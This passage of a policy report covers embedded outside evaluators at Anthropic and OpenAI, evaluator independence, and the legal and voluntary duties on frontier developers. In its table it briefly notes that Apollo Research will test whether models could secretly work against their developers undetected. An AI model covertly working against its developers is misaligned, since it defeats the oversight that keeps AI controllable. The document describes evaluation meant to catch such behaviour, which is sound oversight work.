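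The investigation may also have harmed staff who help outsiders. thezvi reports that OpenAI later dismissed three safety researchers who were closely involved with METR's report, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators.

### Evaluators inside the companies

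In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. These *embedded evaluators* could observe a model during its development instead of receiving it days before launch.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a good case for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Apollo argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model can cause harm while only staff are using it, and many risks depend on the company's controls as much as on the model. Apollo has an interest in the argument because it hopes to do this work, but the incident does support its case.

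Anthropic acted first, announcing in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 18, 2026) that a team led by Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would test models and safeguards. Embedded evaluators are supposed to see models during training, follow decisions about deployment and speak directly to employees. They can also report incidents and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. But Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what they should see or how they should report it, and many details remained unsettled.

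OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on November 16. It already shares early checkpoints with some outside testers, but these four assessors also get access to selected internal material, and at least Apollo and Transluce will work on OpenAI's premises. This table draws on the terms thezvi quotes.

| Organisation | What it will examine | Where its findings go |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two public reports, subject to redaction of confidential information |
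| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI's announcement promises public reporting from the assessments in general |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | OpenAI and the public, but no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing what happens inside models | Mainly OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

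Apollo's team is to stay for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an initial stay of six weeks. Apollo has negotiated fairly strong rights to explain the limits on its work. OpenAI may not ask Apollo to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Before publishing something it learns from an employee, Apollo needs a formal statement from OpenAI or independent evidence, but it can tell readers if OpenAI refuses to provide the statement. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain these conditions as essential to the agreement.

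These arrangements still fall well short of what Altman promised, since the assessors can't read internal messages or speak freely to staff. METR had also proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour, but its assessment is narrower. Mikita Balesni, one of the dismissed researchers, recalls outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access during his last week at OpenAI, and wondering why that was necessary after Altman's promise. According to Boise State Public Radio, OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time.

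Some of OpenAI's caution is reasonable. Companies worry that evaluators could take secrets to rivals, and METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for accessing public models, though it believed they had obtained no sensitive information. OpenAI could address much of this concern by letting assessors read more on OpenAI's own devices, and doesn't also need to choose which employees they may speak to.

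### Access and independence

An evaluator can have excellent access and still be reluctant to deliver bad news, and Accenture is the clearest example. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, although Anthropic eventually wants pooled or government funding. Accenture also has a large business helping clients use Claude. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety* describes plans to train 30,000 people on Anthropic's models and a security product built on those models. A finding that delayed a Claude model could therefore hurt Accenture too.

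On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture does not appear to meet that condition. The researchers also opposed letting companies own evaluators or make any payment depend on what the evaluators find.

METR takes no payment from AI companies or their executives, but it gets free use of some models, shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and has employees with close personal relationships at the companies. METR acknowledges that its need for access to the companies' unreleased models encourages it to stay on good terms with them. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned its independence on similar grounds.

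Completely separating evaluators from the companies they assess would be hard, because only a few dozen organisations do this work and qualified people have usually met through earlier jobs. Removing the largest conflicts and disclosing the rest makes more sense. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which are a start. Anthropic also plans to use several evaluators, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*. That would help if they examine some of the same questions, because if one evaluator softened a finding, another might contradict it.

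For a chief executive deciding on a release, an evaluator's access may matter more than their formal independence, since even an honest evaluator can't help if they saw too little. Regulators and the public need independence more, because they have few other ways to check the evaluator's account. But executives also get worse information if a paid evaluator softens a finding to protect a contract. A fixed term, payment through a third party and the right to report directly to the board would reduce that pressure without reducing access.

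### Legal and voluntary duties

Almost all of this outside work depends on companies' consent. A few rules require or encourage developers to report findings to someone with power over them.

Developers that choose to sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to sending the European Commission's AI Office a model report before they put a model with systemic risk on the market. The report covers their risk assessment, their safeguards and their reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. They don't need the office's approval to release the model. However, the AI Act, which is binding, lets the Commission demand information and, in serious cases, restrict or withdraw a model. The Act's timetable allowed the Commission to start enforcing the rules for these models in August 2026.

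California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, relies more on publication. When large developers release a new frontier model, they must publish a report that summarizes their assessment of catastrophic risks and how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and send it regular summaries of the risks from internal use. The office can't veto a release, but the attorney general can seek penalties from a company that breaks the law.

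NPR's statement that no law mandates third-party evaluation needs some qualification, because Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits of whether companies follow their safety procedures. Such an audit is different from a right to test a model before release. A company could pass the audit and then give an evaluator only four days with its next model.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed on September 29, 2026, is voluntary and unenforceable in court. The companies promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. The accord also calls for a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Having both could be valuable if the auditor reports directly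 to the committee, because directors can overrule a chief executive. If the auditor reports only to the safety team, the committee will hear only what managers choose to pass on.

ITPro reports that OpenAI presents its four embedded assessments as support for its commitments under the accord. But thezvi points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. A board committee would need someone to check this before it could rely on management's account of a release.
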